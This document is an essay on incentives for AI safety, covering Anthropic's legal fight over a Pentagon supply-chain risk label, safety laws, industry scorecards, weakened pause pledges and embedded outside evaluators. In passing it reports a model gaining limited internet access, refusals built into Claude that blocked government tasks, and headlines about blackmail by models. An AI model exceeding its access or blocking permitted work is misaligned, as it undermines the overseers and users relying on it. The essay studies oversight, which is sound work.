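In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped government users from completing tasks, and the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as needed.

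The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without having bad intentions, and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deceptive and subversive acts, not with a supplier that openly enforces its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could allow the law to be used to coerce suppliers.

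The majority's reasoning could also affect ordinary safety work. Every leading company trains its models, to some extent, to refuse dangerous requests. If built-in restrictions can make a supplier a national security risk, the Pentagon could use the same argument against any of these companies. It does not have to, and it would probably leave alone a company that accepts "all lawful uses." The ruling therefore does more to discourage companies from insisting on limits the Pentagon opposes than to discourage testing or security work.

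On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

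### Safety or control of military tools

Hegseth presented the dispute as one about control, accusing Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. On this view, elected officials and the law should decide how soldiers use their tools, and an AI company should no more approve missions than the maker of a fighter jet does. Michael said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to one of its bans if the Pentagon called the company in real time. A commander under attack could hardly rely on this arrangement, however careful the company was.

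Wanting control of military tools is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. At the May appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Wanting that control explains much less well why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work.

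The dispute was also partly about safety, since one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing was that its model was not reliable enough to fire weapons. But the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for poor testing or reward its rivals for better testing. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting and did not call the model unsafe. The Pentagon's blame followed Anthropic's public refusal, as did the credit Anthropic received from chatbot users that week.

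### What the documents reveal about motives

The California court and the appeals court considered much the same events but disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

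Lin used a similar argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for years, and officials raised no concern about a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk.

The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Amodei's refusal of the term or to his criticism of it, because he did both in the same public statement. A better test would compare Anthropic with a company that refused the same term quietly, or with one that criticised the Pentagon but accepted the term. OpenAI's agreement would be a useful comparison only if its terms were equivalent, which is uncertain.

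Other documents support Lin's reading. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. An official could sincerely believe that a new contract would remove the risk, but the government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If that was the concern, it is harder to see how signing would have helped.

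Official records are good evidence of what people wrote and when, but weaker evidence of motive, because officials know a judge may read them. Michael dated the memorandum 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment, so it may have been written to justify a decision already made. The records also can't show whether Anthropic refused out of principle or, as Michael alleged, partly for publicity.

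The government did not treat Anthropic consistently either. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the label in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A company trying to learn what the government rewards would have seen different agencies act in contradictory ways.

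### From company policies to legal duties

Legislation gives companies a more predictable incentive than a dispute with one government department does. California, New York and the European Union have all created legal duties based on safety frameworks, which began as voluntary company policies.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and publish a report with each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company that breaks the law, including by not following its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

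New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce severe risks from their most powerful general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and its safety chapter commits them to writing and following a safety framework. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal is weak evidence of how carefully it tests its models.

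### Whether the law rewards early movers

A company that already has a framework can meet such a law more cheaply than one that has to start from nothing. But it also loses the credit it received for having a framework when its rivals did not.

Suppose Alder, the careful company in the earlier example, spends $10 million a year on a framework and the testing it requires, while Birch spends nothing. If Alder's reputation brings in an extra $6 million, Alder is $4 million worse off than Birch. A law that makes Birch do the same work closes the $4 million gap, because it removes both Alder's extra cost and its extra credit. If Alder's reputation had been worth $15 million, the law would have removed a $5 million lead.

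Requiring the same safety work of every company therefore helps early movers when public credit was too small to cover their costs. This is probably usual for safety work that few customers know about. For a widely publicised policy, losing the credit may matter more. Anthropic, which wrote the first safety framework, endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. This suggests that it did not expect to lose much, although it may have supported the law for other reasons.

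Alder's advantage from being early may not last. Birch will have to hire testers quickly, but it can copy much of Alder's published policy. To stand out again, Alder would need to do more than the law requires and persuade outsiders that the difference matters.

Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to make vague ones. If Alder promises an outside audit every year and Birch promises to "consider" one, only Alder would break its promise by skipping the audit. SaferAI's scorecard, by contrast, gives higher marks for firm promises. SB 53 reduces the incentive to be vague by listing topics that every framework must cover, but it leaves companies considerable freedom to decide how strict to be.

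### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement with President Trump. The other companies that signed were OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

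The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set dates in January for board reviews and for standards on internal controls.

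A voluntary agreement can still influence companies if they expect it to become compulsory. The White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that hires a serious auditor now would be ready for such a law, but one that expects the idea to fade may do only enough to meet the deadline.

### The same duty and the same credit

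The Accord gives its signatories the same official approval, although the AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic far above xAI. SB 53 also requires companies to have a framework but not an excellent one, so frameworks can differ widely. If a bank treats a signature or a published framework as proof of safety, careful and careless companies will get equal credit and neither will have a reason to be safe.

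Reporting rules that apply to every company can make public credit more accurate if they produce comparable facts. If every company must report on each new model, outsiders can compare the reports and notice what is missing. A company that omits a required item can't rely on readers to assume that it never ran the test. This would weaken the protection that companies get from staying silent in Dye's model of disclosure.

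For incident reports, the rules that improve safety can differ from the rules that make public credit accurate. Under SB 53, the state publishes summaries of incidents without naming the companies. A company can therefore admit a problem without drawing headlines, which should reduce the penalty for disclosure and help officials learn about failures. But the public can't tell from the summaries which company had the most incidents or was most honest about them.

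The Accord's auditors could supply some of the missing evidence on hidden safety work if they have enough access. Several companies had already admitted outside evaluators voluntarily, but a common requirement would also cover those that had not. The usefulness of the audits depends largely on who chooses the auditor, since a company can look for a lenient one, and on whether all auditors apply the same standard. If the auditors report only to the companies and the government, a bank choosing between Google and xAI will know that both have an auditor but not what the auditors found.

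## How AI companies have responded to grades and publicity

Public credit can increase safety work only if companies notice it and do more of whatever earned it. The Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index have both graded many of the same companies several times, so their editions offer the best evidence on whether this happens. Companies have published more when graders asked them to. There is much less evidence that a grade has led any company to adopt a costly safety practice, and since 2025 several have weakened promises that graders wanted them to keep.

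### What companies told the Transparency Index

The Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators in October 2023 and May 2024, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Some of this rise probably came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked each company to submit a report, so they were less likely to miss information the company had already published.

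But companies also released new information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that they made new disclosures on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would have been about 44 without the new disclosures. AI21 Labs published its first model card during the process and gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one point.

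Companies sometimes met only the easiest indicators on a topic. Twelve of the 14 developers described their model's risks, but only five had evaluated it for unintentional harms such as bias, and only four for malicious use. Describing risks can take an afternoon, whereas evaluating them takes staff and computing power. Scores on the treatment of data workers rose partly because three developers stated that they used no outside workers, a disclosure that did not improve working conditions.

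In 2025 the average score fell to about 40, but Wan and colleagues had kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 others and written 55 new ones. Some indicators also became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

If Birch meets 60 of the old indicators and the graders replace 30 of those with harder ones that it doesn't meet, its score halves even though it has withdrawn no documents. A company's score can also rise without any new disclosure if the new indicators favour what it already publishes. A fairer comparison would mark the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

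The new indicators can't fully explain the lower scores, because companies' scores fell by very different amounts: Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral and Anthropic had stopped submitting their own reports, which may have lowered their scores, but Meta did submit one. Fewer companies were willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted a report, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One company said its team was too busy. More companies would presumably find the time if a good transparency score brought in much business.

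Companies responded most clearly during the 2025 grading. After seeing their draft scores, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. Wan and colleagues also credit the Index with getting companies to disclose information about security against theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures. The two groups of companies differ, and describing security measures does not make a model harder to steal, but the Index probably made some hidden work a little more visible.

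### Whether the grades caused the changes

No company appears to have publicly named its grade as the reason for changing a safety practice. The closest evidence comes from the graders. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said the AI Safety Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. He also said that more than half the companies had answered the institute's survey, whereas few had been interested at first. The share that answered has risen since the first edition, but it fell slightly between the last two.

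Mistral, which came last, disputed the method instead. It told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls. Low-ranked business schools had likewise attacked their rankings. Mistral's objection is partly valid for the tests of model behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the company has no safety framework.

Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the Transparency Index because customers had asked about the transparency of their products. This suggests that the incentive came from business customers and that the Index was a convenient way to answer them. The 2025 results fit this explanation, since the top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses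 to prioritise transparency. Both explanations may be true, because a company's choices depend partly on what its customers want.

Comparing companies that have been graded with companies that haven't is one way to isolate the effect of grading. Bommasani and colleagues describe an audit of face recognition systems, which found that those from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. When Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' systems again a year later, the gaps had narrowed considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as those it had found. This is good evidence that publicity can improve a product, at least when outsiders can measure the fault directly and the company can fix it.

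The same comparison gives a weaker result for AI transparency. In 2024, developers that the Index had graded before scored only one point more, on average, than those it was grading for the first time. The newcomers had volunteered and could read the indicators in advance, so the prospect of being graded may have affected them too. Four of the six newcomers also released open models, which tends to raise a transparency score. Still, the comparison offers little evidence that being graded once makes a company much more transparent.

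### Cheap documents and costly practices

The AI Safety Index covers practices that cost more than disclosure. The table follows some of them from the July 2025 edition onwards.

| Practice | July 2025 | Later editions |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a whistleblowing policy | OpenAI only | Anthropic too, by July 2026 |
| xAI's safety framework | A draft | A finished version by December 2025 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Substantive tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | More tests at Meta by July 2026, but large gaps at xAI |
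| Trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous biology | Anthropic only | None on any company's flagship model |
| Not training on users' conversations by default | Anthropic only | Anthropic gave this up in August 2025 |

The first two improvements were documents. Meta's extra testing took substantial resources, though it came after a change of leadership that, according to the reviewers, also changed the company's attitude to risk. In the last two rows, a company dropped burdensome practices that graders had praised it for. A biology trial requires recruiting people, giving only some of them the model's help and comparing their results. A company that doesn't train on users' conversations gives up valuable data.

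Anthropic received no visible penalty in the Index for the missing trial, and its grade for risk assessment rose from C+ to B in the edition that noted it. The penalty for the new policy on users' conversations was small. Anthropic's grade for current harms fell from B− to C+, and the Future of Life Institute says the policy contributed, but the grade had returned to B− by July 2026.

Companies did not always follow advice, even when it required little effort. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had done so, though Google DeepMind and Meta had described parts of theirs in the institute's survey. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which were advised to publish a safety framework, still had none.

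Anthropic's policy may not be a response to the grade either, since California passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, in the same period. OpenAI had published its own policy only after reporters revealed that the company restricted what former employees could say about it. In that case, bad publicity about a specific, checkable fault seems to have worked faster than a general grade.

The Index's questions and graders have also changed. In December 2025, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks and added a different set of benchmarks. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C− in that edition, which might be due to worse models, different tests or both. The panel grew from six reviewers to eight, and then two left and one joined before the July 2026 edition. Some grades may therefore have changed even though the companies' safety practices had not.

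### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause developing and releasing a model that was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. The company replaced these versions with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. GovAI describes the main changes.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
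| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic would pause | No promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and may come down if rivals are less careful | Start lower, and go up if rivals' do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Reports to the public | System cards | System cards, a Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

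The company kept its existing safeguards, including filters against chemical and biological weapons content, but weakened its promises about future, more capable models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Askell and colleagues described this collective action problem in 2019.

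GovAI accepts that the problem is real but doubts that it justifies every change. By Anthropic's own logic, it should be campaigning harder for regulation that would bind its rivals. It could also have made promises that would not slow it down much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a very capable model. Competition explains why Anthropic would drop a promise that might delay it by months, but not why it left out promises like these.

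### Whether the new reports make up for it

The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. GovAI points out that Anthropic still gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. The company may therefore have received credit for more than two years for a firmer promise than it had made.

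Anthropic also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty. If the evidence on whether a model has reached a dangerous level is ambiguous, and a finding that it has would mean a four-month delay, the people judging the evidence have a strong reason to decide that the model falls just short. Without an automatic pause, they have less reason to avoid acknowledging the danger.

That admission could be useful to outsiders. In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it decided to go ahead. GovAI knew of no other leading company that did this in a structured way. However, it noted that California and the EU already expect companies to provide broadly similar information, so Anthropic might have had to write much of it anyway.

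One weakness of the reports is that Anthropic writes them itself, and the policy requires an outside review only if the model is exceptionally capable and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. The reports may also attract little attention. A long document concluding that the risk is too high, but that the company will continue because its rivals are doing so, is much easier to ignore than a halt to work on the company's best model, which would make the news and might lead a government to act.

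GovAI first reacted negatively to the new policy, but came to think that Anthropic was right to drop a promise it probably would not have kept. This is a reasonable defence of replacing the promise, but whether the replacement is better depends on whether anyone acts on the reports. Chatbot users showed little interest in the change when they moved to Claude in large numbers four days later.

### What Anthropic's grade rewarded

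Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index both before and after it dropped the promise. Its overall score was almost the same, and its grade for safety frameworks went up.

| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B− |
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A− | B− | B |
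| Information sharing | A− | A− | B+ |
| Overall score | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |

Anthropic's rise from C+ to B− may have been tiny. Its framework scored 2.65 in December, and a B− begins at 2.7. The change in the panel could easily account for 0.05 points. Even so, a reader might have expected the grade to fall.

The reviewers praised the new framework's detailed definitions, threat modelling and provisions for outside review. One of them also wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the retreat. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether that reviewer gave Anthropic a lower grade because of the retreat and was outweighed by the others.

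The grade may have rewarded a thorough document more than a demanding promise, which would be the bias towards published documents that critics of scorecards worry about. Alternatively, the reviewers, like GovAI, may have thought the old promise was worth little and valued the new reports. Publishing separate marks for the strength of a company's commitments and the detail of its framework would help to show which explanation is right.

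Anthropic's rank is even less informative than its grade, because its closest rivals had weakened their promises too. If all the companies become less careful by the same amount, their ranks don't change. A customer who chose the highest-ranked company in July 2026 would have given Anthropic the same credit whether or not it had kept its promise to pause.

### Weaker promises at other companies

According to the Index's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated from promises to pause. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The reviewers said Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Between 2024 and 2026, all three companies and Anthropic also reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

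The reviewers warned that promises that depend on what competitors do encourage a collective race to the bottom. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's new policy, so Anthropic's policy cannot have started the retreat. Both companies may have been responding to the same competition.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. No company offered to stop before the others, and the Future of Life Institute notes that all of these statements were conditional on several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify.

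Yet OpenAI did pause some of its own training in August 2026, and again in September after a model gained limited internet access. It didn't wait for competitors to join either pause. The weaker wording in its framework hadn't prevented it from stopping when it had a security problem of its own to fix. The pauses lasted about two weeks, much shorter than one that might last until new safeguards existed, but they show that a company can do more or less than it promises in writing.

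### The "race to the top"

Anthropic hoped that visible good practice would put pressure on rivals to match it. The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that this can work. Eleven companies adopted one after Anthropic did, and GovAI says many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Having an existing example probably made the idea easier for others to adopt.

But governments were also asking for frameworks, first at the Seoul summit and later in law. According to the July 2026 Index, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's code of practice also names. Governments therefore gave companies a reason to write frameworks, though Anthropic may have influenced the contents.

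Practices that governments did not require are a better test of the effect of grades and publicity, and they spread much less. In July 2026, Anthropic was still the only company in the Index to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its chatbot) and a full description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published only the description. xAI had released some of its prompts, but it began doing so after two controversies over unauthorised changes to them, so embarrassment explains the release better than imitation does. By contrast, all the Chinese companies in the December 2025 Index labelled AI-generated content, because Chinese law requires it.

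More companies publish system cards than publish the safety tests the cards are supposed to contain. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published evaluations of the models' risks at the time of release. Test results that make a model look capable help sell it, while results that make it look dangerous can lead to lawsuits or to headlines like the ones about blackmail.

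Large companies may be competing mainly to avoid the bottom of the rankings. The 2025 Transparency Index scored 13 companies, and the five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five don't want a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a careful company can push its rivals to improve only until they no longer look bad.

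Anthropic's new policy commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it could match them at a similar cost. This could work for a published filter that others can test. It is less likely to work for security against theft, since Anthropic will rarely have strong evidence of how well a rival protects its models. And if two companies have each promised to match the other, both will stay where they are unless one has another reason to improve.

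The beliefs of a company's leaders could be that reason. Anthropic's founders may have written the first framework because they were worried about the risks, and published it hoping to influence others. But leaders' worry is not enough. Elon Musk regularly speaks about the extreme risks of AI, yet xAI received a failing grade. The reviewers also contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis with Google's opposition to safety laws.

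### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have recently begun to let outsiders examine work that the public can't see. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

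In November, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI.

These arrangements could fill a gap in earlier outside testing. The July 2026 Index found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI also said that many of its own staff were using the model before outside tests finished. An evaluator who works inside the company can examine that early period, and may also be able to see how long staff had for testing and whether anyone responded to an internal alarm, neither of which a system card can prove.

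Evaluators' rights to publish matter as much as their access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Some limits are necessary for security, but a delay could distort public credit. If OpenAI launched a model in March and an assessor's critical report came out in May, many customers would have chosen the model before they could read the report.

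The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. An examiner works for a regulator, and a bank cannot send one away. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, which gives METR some reason to be tactful. But METR's reputation depends on its independence, and Anthropic would attract suspicion if it expelled evaluators just before a critical report.

METR's presence at both companies could make public credit more accurate, because METR could apply the same standard to each rival's hidden work. It would need similar access at each company and permission to publish comparable findings. If one report covers security and the other covers only deception by models, readers still won't know which company is more careful.

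OpenAI announced its agreements a month after Anthropic, which fits a race to the top, but it probably needed longer than a month to negotiate with four organisations. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord in September, which included commitments on audits, and OpenAI had just had to explain how a model gained internet access. Either the accord or the incident could have been enough to prompt OpenAI's agreements.

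### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was also in a dispute about how its staff had dealt with METR. On 9 October 2026, it announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

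The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish staff who share secrets, even with an organisation it trusts, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. The later agreement with METR shows that OpenAI was not trying to keep METR out altogether. The agreement is consistent with OpenAI's account, but OpenAI could also have made it to repair its reputation after the dismissals.

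Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make hidden work harder to check. Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them which documents to ask for and which tests went badly. An engineer who believes three colleagues were dismissed for talking to METR may answer its questions more cautiously, and METR may not realise what it has missed.

A good whistleblowing policy is supposed to prevent this, and OpenAI was the first company in the Index to publish one. But staff will judge a policy by how the company treats the first people who rely on it. In July, three months before the dismissals, reviewers had already concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.
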